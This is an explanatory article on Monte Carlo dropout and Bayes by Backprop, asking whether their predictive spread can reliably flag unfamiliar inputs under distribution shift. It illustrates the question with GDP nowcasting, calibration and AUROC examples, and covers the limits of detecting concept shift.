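# Monte Carlo Dropout and Bayes by Backprop as Alarms for Unfamiliar Inputs

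## How the two methods produce a predictive spread

Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop, both from 2015, estimate the uncertainty of a neural network's predictions. In both methods, the user runs the network many times on the same input, with slightly different internal settings each time. The user then treats the standard deviation of the resulting predictions, called the predictive spread, as a sign of how far to trust them. For a classifier, which picks among categories, the corresponding quantity is the disagreement between runs.

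The spread could serve as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on one sort of data will produce an answer for any input. If the spread widened whenever an input was unlike the training data, a deployed system could hand such cases to a person. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016), the founding paper of Monte Carlo dropout, describes this use with two examples, a post office that sorts letters by zip code and a system that runs critical equipment in a nuclear power plant. Whether the spread can do this depends first on how the method produces it.

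### From one network to many

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. An input, such as a list of economic indicators or the pixels of an image, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The last layer outputs the prediction. Training starts from random weights, and a loss function measures the distance between the predictions and the known outcomes. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus, from the last layer back to the first, to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Training adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the cycle many thousands of times.

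Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, which gives a single number for each input. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced Bayes by Backprop, describes these weights as a point estimate, the weights under which the training data would have been most probable. Many other settings would have fitted the same data about as well. Their predictions must roughly agree where there are data but can differ elsewhere, and a point estimate does not capture those differences.

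Classifiers output probabilities, but Gal and Ghahramani warn against reading these as confidence. The probabilities come from the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Outside the range of the training data, a fitted score may continue along its trend and become large. The softmax turns a large score into a probability close to 1, so the classifier can assign a class with apparent certainty to a point far from anything in the training set.

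Bayesian inference assigns probabilities to all possible settings of a network's weights instead of choosing one. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights chosen before seeing the data. A common prior makes small weights more probable than large ones. The likelihood is the probability of the observed outcomes given a particular setting of the weights. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the data. To predict, one averages the predictions of all possible settings, counting each in proportion to its setting's posterior probability. Blundell and colleagues compare this to using an ensemble of infinitely many networks. The average is the prediction, and an alarm would use the spread of the individual predictions around it.

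Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of practical size. Both methods therefore settle for a stand-in, a simpler distribution q over the weights from which a computer can draw samples cheaply. Variational inference is a procedure for choosing it: fix a family of simple distributions, then adjust the parameters of q until q lies as close to the posterior as the family permits. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the average, over weights drawn from q, of log q(w) − log P(w given data). The posterior in that expression is unknown, but Bayes' rule splits it into the prior, the likelihood and a constant, and the constant has no effect on where the minimum lies. That leaves a cost that a computer can estimate:

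cost = KL(q from prior) − average over q of log P(data given w)

The first term grows as q moves away from the prior, and the second grows as q puts more probability on weights that fit the data badly. Researchers often maximize the negative of this loss, which is called the evidence lower bound.

### Ignorance and noise

*Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) gives the usual definitions of two kinds of predictive uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model best explains the data, and it falls as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself, such as measurement error, and more data of the same kind do not remove it. For example, ten thousand tosses of a coin give a close estimate of the probability of heads, but the next toss remains uncertain.

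An alarm for unfamiliar inputs needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, because a noisy outcome is no evidence that the input is unfamiliar. Both methods represent epistemic uncertainty by the scatter of the sampled predictions and aleatoric uncertainty by a separate noise term. Gal and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty is smaller near the training data and larger far from them. Ideally a posterior would behave this way, but an approximation to it may not.

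### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell and colleagues chose about the simplest q available. Under q, each weight has its own normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and is independent of the others (the mean-field approximation). Training therefore finds two numbers per weight instead of the usual one, so the largest network in their experiments, with 2.4 million weights, needs 4.8 million parameters. Since σ must stay positive, the algorithm stores a number ρ that can take any value and computes σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)).

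The loss is an average over random draws, but backpropagation needs an expression that it can differentiate with respect to μ and σ. To provide one, Bayes by Backprop draws from a fixed distribution that depends on neither parameter, then scales each draw by σ and shifts it by μ.

1. Draw a random number ε from the standard normal distribution for every weight.
2. Set w = μ + σ × ε. A weight with μ = 0.50 and σ = 0.05 that draws ε = −1.2 takes the value 0.44 on this step.
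3. Run the network with these weights and compute f = log q(w) − log P(w) − log P(data given w).
4. Find the derivative of f with respect to w. The gradient for μ is this derivative plus the direct effect of μ on f. The gradient for ρ is the same derivative multiplied by ε / (1 + exp(−ρ)), plus the direct effect of ρ on f.
5. Subtract a small multiple of each gradient from μ and from ρ.

The derivative in step 4 contains exactly the gradient that ordinary backpropagation computes anyway, which is why the method needs little new machinery.

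Of the three terms of f, log q(w) is lower on average for a wide distribution than for a narrow one, so minimising it increases σ. The prior term stops σ from growing far beyond the width of the prior. The likelihood term reduces σ wherever random changes to the weight worsen the fit. σ should therefore end up small relative to |μ| for weights that matter to the fit, but not for those that hardly matter. Blundell and colleagues tested this on a network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by ranking the weights by the ratio of |μ| to σ and setting the lowest-ranked ones to zero. The test error stayed at 1.24% with three quarters of the weights removed, and rose only to 1.29% with 95% removed. The learned widths therefore carry information about how tightly the data constrain each weight.

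At prediction time, the user draws a new ε for every weight, runs the network, records the prediction and repeats. The mean of the recorded predictions is the forecast, and their standard deviation is the spread. With a well-chosen prior, the method does not reduce accuracy. On MNIST, networks with 1,200 units in each layer had an error of 1.32% with such a prior, compared with 1.36% with dropout and 1.88% with plain training. With an ordinary Gaussian prior, the error was 2.04%, worse than with plain training.

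The paper that introduced Bayes by Backprop reports one experiment showing that the spread grows away from the data. Blundell and colleagues generated noisy points from a wavy curve with a single input variable and fitted an ordinary network and a Bayes by Backprop network to them. Where there were no data, the ordinary network settled on one particular extrapolation and its variance fell to zero, while the interquartile range of the Bayes by Backprop predictions, which covers the middle half of them, widened. The result is clear, but the experiment was small, and the researchers judged the result by eye without comparing the range with the one an exact posterior would give. They also acknowledged that variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty, though they saw no ill effects of this in their own experiments.

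### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was already a common training technique when Gal and Ghahramani took it up. It reduces overfitting by switching off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Normally, every neuron is on at prediction time, and the weights are scaled to compensate. Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch off neurons at random during prediction.

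For each neuron that feeds into a layer of weights, the procedure draws a 1 with probability p, the keep probability, or a 0 with probability 1 − p, the dropout rate. (Some authors use p for the dropout rate instead.) It multiplies each neuron's output by its draw, and the thinned network makes a prediction. It repeats this with a new random mask each time, for T passes in total. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their figures and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. Because the method doesn't change training, it also works on networks that were trained with dropout for other reasons, which explains much of its popularity.

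The variance of the T predictions is not yet the full predictive variance, because it covers only the disagreement among thinned networks. The outcome itself is noisy too. Gal and Ghahramani add a constant for this:

total variance = 1/τ + variance of the T predictions

The precision τ is the inverse of the noise variance, and it depends on the training set-up through the identity τ = p × l² / (2 × N × λ). N is the number of training examples, λ is the weight decay (the strength of the penalty on large weights), and l is the prior length-scale, which expresses how smooth one expects the function to be.

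The quality of the total can depend heavily on this constant. In tests on ten regression datasets, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the τ that gave the best log-likelihood on held-out data, a score that rewards both accurate predictions and uncertainty of the right size. On Boston house prices, Monte Carlo dropout scored −2.46. The same experiment with a dropout rate of zero, and so no spread, scored −2.59, hardly worse than the −2.57 of probabilistic back-propagation, another Bayesian method. A good log-likelihood is therefore weak evidence that the spread itself is very informative.

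The paper takes its title from the claim that all this amounts to Bayesian inference. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its covariance function specifies how the function's values at any two inputs vary together. Under the most common choice, values far from the data are almost uncorrelated with the observed ones, so the uncertainty there returns to the level of the prior. Researchers had long known that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process. Gal and Ghahramani used a deep Gaussian process, a stack of such models, with a covariance function that follows from the network's non-linearity. They chose q to be the distribution over weight matrices in which random columns are zero. After some approximations, the variational cost for this q has the same form as the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay,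 so on this view training a network with that loss is already variational inference.

The derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights. According to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation: Appendix* (2015), using dropout before only some layers treats those layers as Bayesian and the rest as point estimates. Practitioners often use dropout this way, as Gal and Ghahramani did in their image experiment.

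"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" mainly tested extrapolation on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units were trained on the earlier part of the series and then had to extend it. At a point far beyond the data, the network with ordinary dropout predicted a plainly wrong value and gave no indication of uncertainty. The Monte Carlo version was also wrong, but its band was wide. Further out, the band depended on the type of neuron. With ReLU neurons, whose output can rise without limit, the spread kept increasing with distance. With tanh neurons, whose output levels off, it stayed bounded, and the paper drew that band at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible. The paper treats this difference as expected, because different non-linearities correspond to different covariance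 functions. It is still awkward for an alarm that, with the same data and method, the choice of neuron determines whether the spread keeps growing.

For classification, Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps and ran 100 passes at each. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For an image in the middle of the sequence, the softmax outputs could scatter over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, even though a single pass might have returned "5" with high probability. They remark that one would want the system to ask a person to label such an image.

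### A worked example

Suppose a network estimates the current quarter's GDP growth before the statistical office publishes it. Five passes for one quarter give annual rates of 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.8 per cent, with a mean of 2.2. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.16, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.36. Their average, 0.116, is the variance, and its square root, 0.34 percentage points, is the predictive spread.

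If the keep probability is 0.8, the length-scale is 1, the number of training examples is 200 and the weight decay is 0.0005, then τ = 0.8 / (2 × 200 × 0.0005) = 4, and the noise variance is 1/4 = 0.25. The total variance is 0.116 + 0.25 = 0.366, so the standard deviation is 0.60.

For a more unusual quarter, the five passes give 0.2, 1.2, 2.2, 3.2 and 4.2. The mean is again 2.2, so the nowcast alone does not show that the quarter is unusual. The variance of the predictions is 2.0 and the spread is 1.41; the total variance is 2.25, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Compared with the previous example, the spread is about four times as large, but the total standard deviation is only two and a half times as large because both totals include the same noise term. The total standard deviation is therefore the one to use for an interval around the nowcast, while the spread is better for judging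 whether the quarter is out of the ordinary.

In *Generating density nowcasts for U.S. GDP growth with deep learning*, Németh and Hadházi (2024) apply both methods to this task. They use the mean of the sampled predictions as the nowcast and describe their standard deviation as a way to assess uncertainty. Bayes by Backprop differs from the example only in how it generates the five numbers.

### What fixes the width

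Even if the arithmetic is correct, 0.34 may be the wrong width for the spread, because the width depends on settings that the user chooses.

For Bayes by Backprop one can solve a simple case by hand. Take a single weight with a normal prior of standard deviation s. Let h measure how sharply the fit worsens as the weight moves off its best value; h grows with the number of training examples that bear on the weight. Let c be the factor by which the user multiplies the KL term in the cost, with c = 1 for the correct Bayesian cost. The part of the cost that involves σ is c × (σ²/(2s²) − log σ) + h × σ²/2, and setting its derivative to zero gives

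σ² = 1 / (1/s² + h/c)

With s = 1, h = 99 and c = 1, the learned σ is 0.1. Tripling the prior width s changes σ by less than half a per cent, because the data constrain the weight much more than the prior does. If h = 0, the data don't constrain the weight at all, and σ equals s. The factor c, by contrast, affects only weights that the data constrain. Lowering it to 0.1 has the same effect as having ten times as much data, and reduces σ from 0.1 to about 0.03.

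Blundell and colleagues tried several priors, each a mixture of a wide and a narrow normal distribution. The wide part had a standard deviation of 1, 0.37 or 0.14, and the narrow part had one between about 0.0025 and 0.0003. They recommend choosing among such settings by cross-validation, which measures performance on held-out data of the familiar kind. Such data are a poor guide to the width of the weights they don't constrain, which are the weights that matter for unfamiliar inputs. Blundell and colleagues also changed how the KL term enters the training, which processes the data in small batches. They assigned about half of the term to the first batch, a quarter to the second, and so on. Because these shares add up to one, this changes the course of the training but not the total cost over a full pass. Multiplying the whole term by a constant below one, as in the calculation above, does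 change the target.

The prior also acts on the means. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the KL term as a form of weight decay when the prior is normal and centred on zero, with a strength that depends on the standard deviations of the prior and of q. A narrow prior therefore pulls the means towards zero and also reduces the standard deviations of q.

More settings affect the spread in Monte Carlo dropout. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, describes them. For a network of a given size, a lower dropout rate gives a smaller spread. A shorter prior length-scale makes the sampled functions more erratic and so gives a larger spread. Networks with more parameters tend to give larger uncertainty far from the data because they can fit the same observations in more ways. The dropout rate does not always have a large effect. In the carbon dioxide test,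 tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 began with different spreads but ended with almost the same one, presumably because the weights had adjusted to the rate during training.

### The dispute over dropout

The user chooses both the prior and the dropout rate, but only the rate has caused a long dispute. Defenders of Monte Carlo dropout accept the derivation; *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a review, describes training with dropout and weight decay as "proper variational inference at no extra cost". Critics reply that a genuine posterior narrows as evidence comes in, but a dropout rate that the user fixes in advance cannot respond to evidence.

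An early complaint about dropout came from research on reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and needs to know what it has not yet explored. The appendix to *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) reports a small regression exercise in which the functions sampled by dropout were spiky, their mean went far outside the range of the data, and their spread was almost zero wherever there were observations, even noisy ones. The small spread near observations is not a serious problem for an alarm, which should have low epistemic uncertainty where data are plentiful.

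The more serious argument is the one by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that with a fixed dropout rate and a fixed weight penalty the distribution of predictions stays the same if one duplicates the dataset. Seeing everything once or a thousand times makes no difference. The authors concede that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", and one can object that under Gal and Ghahramani's identity the weight decay ought to change with N. But the appendix to *Randomized Prior Functions* has an example that survives the objection. A network with d units, each kept with probability p, has to estimate nothing more than the average of a random quantity. The solution satisfies

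spread = mean prediction × √((1 − p) / (d × p))

Neither the number of observations nor the weight decay appears in the ratio. With 100 units and a keep probability of 0.5, the square root is 0.1. If the true average is 50, the spread is about 5 whether there are ten observations or ten million. If the true average is close to zero, so is the spread, however few observations there are.

That is a toy model, and deeper networks have more room to adjust. But Osband and colleagues found that the spread also failed to narrow in a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units. Gal and Ghahramani's original paper on Monte Carlo Dropout contains weak evidence of the same problem. They used dropout to guide a simulated agent through a maze-like world. It learned much faster at first than the agent it was compared with, but stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which they explain was because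 it was still making random moves.

For an alarm, the spread must be reliably lower on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones, but it need not reach zero. A minimum spread that more data cannot reduce leaves less room for contrast between the two. If that minimum also rises and falls with the size of the prediction, as it does in the toy model, some of the variation in the spread has nothing to do with familiarity.

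Gal and colleagues had already accepted the main point of the objection in 2017. They write that with a fixed dropout rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, but it cannot shrink them to zero and still explain the data. They call this a "degeneracy". One remedy is to try several rates and keep the one with the best log-likelihood on held-out data. Their own remedy, Concrete dropout, makes the rate a parameter of q and learns it by gradient descent.

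Two changes allow the method to learn the dropout rate during training. The first adds a term to the training loss that depends only on the rate and pulls it towards 0.5, more strongly in large layers and more weakly as the dataset grows. The second replaces dropout's on/off switch, which can't be differentiated, with a random number between 0 and 1 that usually falls very close to 0 or 1. One test trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on datasets of 10 to 10,000 points, generated from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1. As the data grew, the epistemic spread shrank and the estimate of the noise approached its true value. The learned rates started near 0.5 in every layer and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4.

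So the spread can respond to data when the dropout rate is learned. In his thesis, Gal proves that in the linear case, as the data increase without limit, the best rate is zero and q shrinks to a single point. This convergence may be slow, since the rate in the experiment was still 0.2 to 0.4 with ten thousand points, which are ample for fitting a straight line. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation, but note that there is no guarantee of how quickly or how closely it approaches exact inference.

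The evidence lower bound is not always a reliable guide to choosing the dropout rate. Gal compared networks with different rates on a small regression problem. With the precision τ set to 50 or 20, the rates with a higher bound also predicted better. With τ = 10, a rate of 0.5 had a higher bound than no dropout but predicted worse. One explanation he considers is that the rate may be part of the model rather than a parameter of the approximation. Bounds for different rates would then be bounds on different quantities, and comparing them would reveal little about which rate is better.

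In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) conclude that it is not. In their formulation, dropout either leaves each weight at its fitted value or sets it to zero, so a model with ten weights has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, and all other settings have probability zero. They fitted such a model to data from a function that it could represent exactly, but none of the 1,024 settings produced that function. The KL divergence of the dropout approximation from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 3.2 for a mean-field normal distribution.

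The infinity is less serious than it sounds, because any finite collection of networks gives the truth probability zero. This includes a thousand perfect draws from the exact posterior, whose scatter would serve an alarm very well. Their other objection is harder to answer. All 1,024 candidates come from setting entries to zero in one fitted list of weights, so the fitted weights also determine the scatter, and q cannot be wide in some directions and narrow in others to match the evidence. On this analysis, the several clusters in the resulting distribution, which Gal and Ghahramani had presented as a property of their q, are an artefact of the design.

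The variational objective behind dropout also has a technical fault. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) show in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that it is ill-defined, because the KL divergence between a handful of isolated points and a smooth prior is infinite. The original derivation replaced each point with a very narrow normal distribution, but Gal's thesis notes that the bound diverges as the width of these distributions goes to zero. Gal proposes a prior over the finite set of numbers that a computer can represent. This removes the infinity and leaves the training gradients unchanged, so the fault affects the Bayesian interpretation of dropout more than its practical use.

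*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) takes a different view and derives dropout's multiplicative noise as part of the prior. Le Folgoc and colleagues offer a similar account. If that is right, training fits the weights to the data, but the masks that make the predictions vary are drawn at prediction time from an assumed distribution that the data never updated.

The argument was still going in December 2025, when *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) appeared. In everyday practice, the dropout rate is chosen more as the critics describe than as in Concrete dropout. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, treats the rate as a value that the user sets rather than a fitted parameter. Le Folgoc and colleagues observe that users typically pick the rate that gives the best accuracy.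 *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) does this with a grid search, which found that accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and the astronomers settled on 12.5%. This is a sensible way to choose a classifier, but it leaves the width of the spread as a by-product, and the search doesn't test how that width changes when the classifier receives a spectrum of an unknown kind.

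## What it would mean for the spread to widen reliably

A spectrum of an unknown kind is one case of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Some shifts change the inputs, some change the relation between inputs and outcome, and some change both. Whether an alarm that uses only the inputs works depends on which kind of shift has happened.

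### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes while the distribution of the outcome at a particular input, P(y given x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons. The pictures look different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. Similarly, if a nowcasting model was trained on unemployment rates between 3 and 10 per cent, and the rate rises to 13 per cent while output falls in the usual proportion, only the inputs have shifted.

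In concept shift, P(y given x) changes, whether or not the inputs do. A model that estimates house prices from floor area and location goes wrong when prices double across the market, even though the houses are the same. The Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from unemployment, is a well-known case in economics. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, a review of economic forecasting, cites evidence that the curve's coefficients vary over time, so the same unemployment rate can go with different inflation in different decades. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), data stream researchers usually call a change in P(x) "virtual drift" and a change in P(y given x) "real drift".

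A classifier has no correct label for an input from a new class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cat-and-dog classifier that is given a picture of an airplane. It may confidently assign one of its labels if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. A program that sorts recessions by cause, with oil prices, monetary policy and financial crises as its categories, would have the same problem with the recession of 2020. *Recovering from COVID* (Stock and Watson, 2025) traces that recession to a single shock that had no precedent in the paper's data and that rose and fell with deaths from the virus.

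Real shifts are often mixtures, and sometimes we cannot tell from the data which kind has occurred. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when some of the new inputs lie where there were no old ones. If unemployment never exceeded 10 per cent in the training data, the old relation between unemployment and output at 13 per cent can only be extrapolated, so there is no observed relation to compare with the new one. Chen and Xia solve this by pairing each new input mainly with old inputs close to it and comparing the outcomes across the pairs. An alarm does not need the distinction in such cases, because an input far outside the old range ought to set it off whether or not the relation has changed there.

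### Recessions and structural breaks

Economists use the term structural break for a lasting change in the relations between economic series or in their volatility. Rossi's examples include the Great Moderation, the sharp fall in the volatility of many American series in the mid-1980s. A recession is different because it may bring extreme input values without changing the relations between series.

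The recession of 2007–09 shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Rossi describes it as a time when relations among economic variables changed abruptly. Stock and Watson (2012), in *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–09 Recession*, had tested this and found little sign of it. They fitted a dynamic factor model, which explains the joint movement of many series by a few common factors, to 200 American series up to the third quarter of 2007. They then used the later values of the model's six factors to calculate what the 200 series should have done. If the relations had changed, the old model would have fitted worse. It explained 64% of the variation in GDP growth after the 2007 peak, compared with 73% over the preceding five decades, and 96% of the variation in employment, compared with 92%. Formal tests rejected stable relations for 12 to 15% of the series, compared with about 5%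 expected by chance, and most of the rejections concerned commodity prices, the duration of unemployment and the money supply. But the shocks were enormous. In late 2008 some measures of financial stress moved by about eight standard deviations.

The model received the factors after the event, so this exercise tests the relations rather than foresight. Rossi shows that the Federal Reserve and professional forecasters badly underestimated the fall in output when forecasting three quarters ahead. The two findings are compatible, because forecasters can fail to predict a large shock that then affects the economy in the same way as earlier shocks. For a nowcast, which uses data from the current quarter, 2008 was therefore mostly a covariate shift.

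The year 2020 was more extreme. Stock and Watson express 128 monthly series in units of their standard deviations before the pandemic. The fifth percentile of these series was −3.6 at the worst point of 2007–09 and −62.7 in 2020. Their older factor model failed completely, and for many variables it predicted a change in the wrong direction. They think the new shock probably hid the old relations for a time rather than ending them. By 2023 the economy was again behaving much as it used to, though they caution that the period since is short. Because the model's failure in 2020 came with such extreme inputs, that year is an easy test for an alarm. If the spread widened in GDP nowcasts for 2020, that would not be evidence that it can reveal a break with less extreme inputs.

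Rossi shows that a structural break, meaning a change in a model's parameters, is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasts to get worse. Suppose the outcome equals β times an input plus noise, and a forecaster who ignores the input always predicts zero. The expected squared error is then the noise variance plus β² times the variance of the input. If β doubles from 1 to 2 while the variance of the input falls from 4 to 1, the second term stays at 4, so the forecasts are as accurate as before even though the relation has changed. If β stays at 1 and the variance of the input rises from 1 to 4, the forecasts get worse even though the relation is stable. The user of an alarm cares about the error, and a structural break is only one of its possible causes.

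### The right size and the right order

One can judge a spread by whether it matches the errors that occur, or by whether it is larger for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

Calibration is the agreement between stated uncertainty and actual errors. For numerical forecasts the usual check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Intervals that claim 90% should contain about 90% of the outcomes. For classifiers, researchers often report the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

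expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 54 right, and 40 predictions with 70% confidence and gets 20 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 0.2. Weighted by each group's share of the predictions, they give a calibration error of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

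Averages like this can hide the failures that an alarm is meant to catch. If 90% intervals cover 95% of outcomes in 90 calm quarters and 45% in 10 recession quarters, their overall coverage is 90%, as intended. Similarly, Rossi reports that American inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and professional forecasters were too low in the 1970s and too high for most of the following decades. The standard test found no bias in either set because the errors cancelled out. The probability ranges that professional forecasters gave for GDP growth were generally wide enough in normal times but too optimistic in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09.

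A model can be well calibrated and still be useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a classifier that always returns the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular case. If 15% of quarters fall in recessions, a forecaster who announces a 15% chance of recession every quarter has an expected calibration error of zero.

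Detection depends only on the order of the spreads. The standard measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a larger spread than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three familiar inputs have spreads of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and three unfamiliar ones have 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2, the unfamiliar input has the larger spread in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Multiplying all six spreads by ten would ruin the calibration but wouldn't change the AUROC, because the order would stay the same.

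Two hypothetical models show that a spread can be good for detection but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Model A has a spread of 1 on every familiar input and 3 on every unfamiliar one, while its typical errors are 1 and 10. Its AUROC is 1, because any threshold between 1 and 3 separates the two groups. But if the errors are normally distributed, a band of two spreads on either side of the prediction contains about 95% of familiar outcomes and only 45% of unfamiliar ones. Model B has a spread of 1 and a typical error of 1 on every input, so its intervals are correct for both groups, but its AUROC is 0.5.

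Rescaling cannot fix Model A. Multiplying its spreads by 10/3 would make them right for unfamiliar inputs but more than three times too large for familiar ones. Choosing that factor also requires observing errors on unfamiliar inputs, which are not available when the system is set up. In practice, Ovadia and colleagues found that adjusting a classifier's probabilities on familiar data gave good calibration on other familiar data but did not guarantee it on shifted data.

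A spread can also grow without being much use for either purpose. Suppose Model C has an average spread of 1.0 on familiar inputs and 1.2 on unfamiliar ones, and individual spreads vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.4. With enough inputs, the 20% increase will be statistically significant. But the AUROC is only about 0.64, because most of the variation in the spread has nothing to do with familiarity. A graph that shows the average spread rising under a shift is therefore weak evidence that the spread works as an alarm, unless it also shows how much the two groups overlap.

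One might object that Model B needs no alarm, because it is as accurate on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, and passing the unfamiliar ones to a person would waste that person's time. Li and colleagues make a similar point about images from a new hospital, for which one would usually prefer a model that handles the difference well to one that only flags it. The AUROC measures how well an alarm detects unfamiliar inputs, but most users want an alarm that detects large errors. The two coincide only if the large errors occur on unfamiliar inputs.

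### The argument for the alarm

The case for using the predictive spread as an alarm needs five premises.

1. Harmful shifts show in the inputs. When a change in the world makes a model's errors larger, the inputs also become unlike the training data.
2. The exact posterior's predictions disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.
3. Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop, which only approximate the posterior, keep that disagreement.
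4. The resulting rise in the spread is large enough to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.
5. A threshold on the spread, fixed beforehand, keeps working once the system is in use.

The spread can serve as an alarm without being calibrated. It may be far too small everywhere, as long as it is larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones and the threshold suits its scale.

Even if premise 2 or premise 3 is false, a crude approximation might happen to give a wide spread on unfamiliar inputs for reasons unconnected with the posterior, and experiments could confirm that the spread separates them well from familiar ones. But there would then be no theoretical reason to expect the same on untested kinds of input, which are the ones an alarm is meant to catch. Premise 1 must hold in any case, because if a shift leaves no trace in the inputs, neither a better approximation nor a better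 threshold will reveal it.

### When the relation changes and the inputs do not

Once training has fixed the distribution q over the weights, the spread at an input x depends only on x, apart from random variation due to the finite number of draws. That variation is also independent of what has happened in the world.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and predicts w × x, and the true relation is y = 2x. After a hundred observations at x = 1, with a noise variance of 1 and a very wide prior, the posterior for w has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the prediction at x = 1 is 2 with a spread of 0.1. If the true relation then changes to y = −x, the prediction and spread stay the same, but the correct value becomes −1. The error at x = 1 rises from 0 to 3, which is thirty times the spread. At x = 2 the error is now 6, while the spread is still 0.2.

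This example uses the exact posterior, so the approximation is not the cause of the failure. The problem is also not limited to Bayesian methods. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift for any model that learns from examples, because the model cannot learn from its training data how to handle arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

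Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, turns the point into a theorem. Let a detector see only scores that a fixed function computes from the inputs, and let it decide whether those inputs come from an old regime or a new one. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates in the two regimes, so guessing gives one half. The theorem states that

best balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + δ)

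Here δ is the total variation distance between the input distributions of the two regimes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The proof uses the classical result that the best possible detector achieves ½ × (1 + the distance between the score distributions). That distance is at most δ, because applying the same function to two sets of inputs cannot move their distributions further apart.

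If the relation changes and the inputs do not, δ is 0 and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This holds for any summary of any number of scores, including the mean and any quantile. Sanderink acknowledges that this limit was already known from research on data streams. The scores in the study came from decision trees, not neural networks, but the proof does not depend on the use of trees, so it also applies to the predictive spread.

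Sanderink illustrates the bound with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Scores pooled over 10,000 corrupted photographs gave an AUROC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the AUROC was 0.500. Identical inputs must give identical scores, so the second result is mainly a check on the arithmetic.

The stock-market part of the study is more relevant to practice. One model ranked up to 100 American shares by expected return, and a second estimated how wrong each ranking was likely to be. These estimates were informative about individual shares, but when averaged over all the shares, they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 for detecting days when the ranking failed. In 2021 the 90-day rankings were on average slightly worse than random, and market volatility did not indicate this. The study covers one group of shares and a ranking model that missed its accuracy target in the final test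 period, so the AUROC may differ in other settings.

How often premise 1 fails depends on how common such shifts are. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular datasets (data in rows and columns, such as economic and clinical records). They found that changes in the relation between inputs and outcome were the most common kind of shift, although most machine learning research concentrates on covariate shift. The comparison does not show whether the inputs also changed in those cases.

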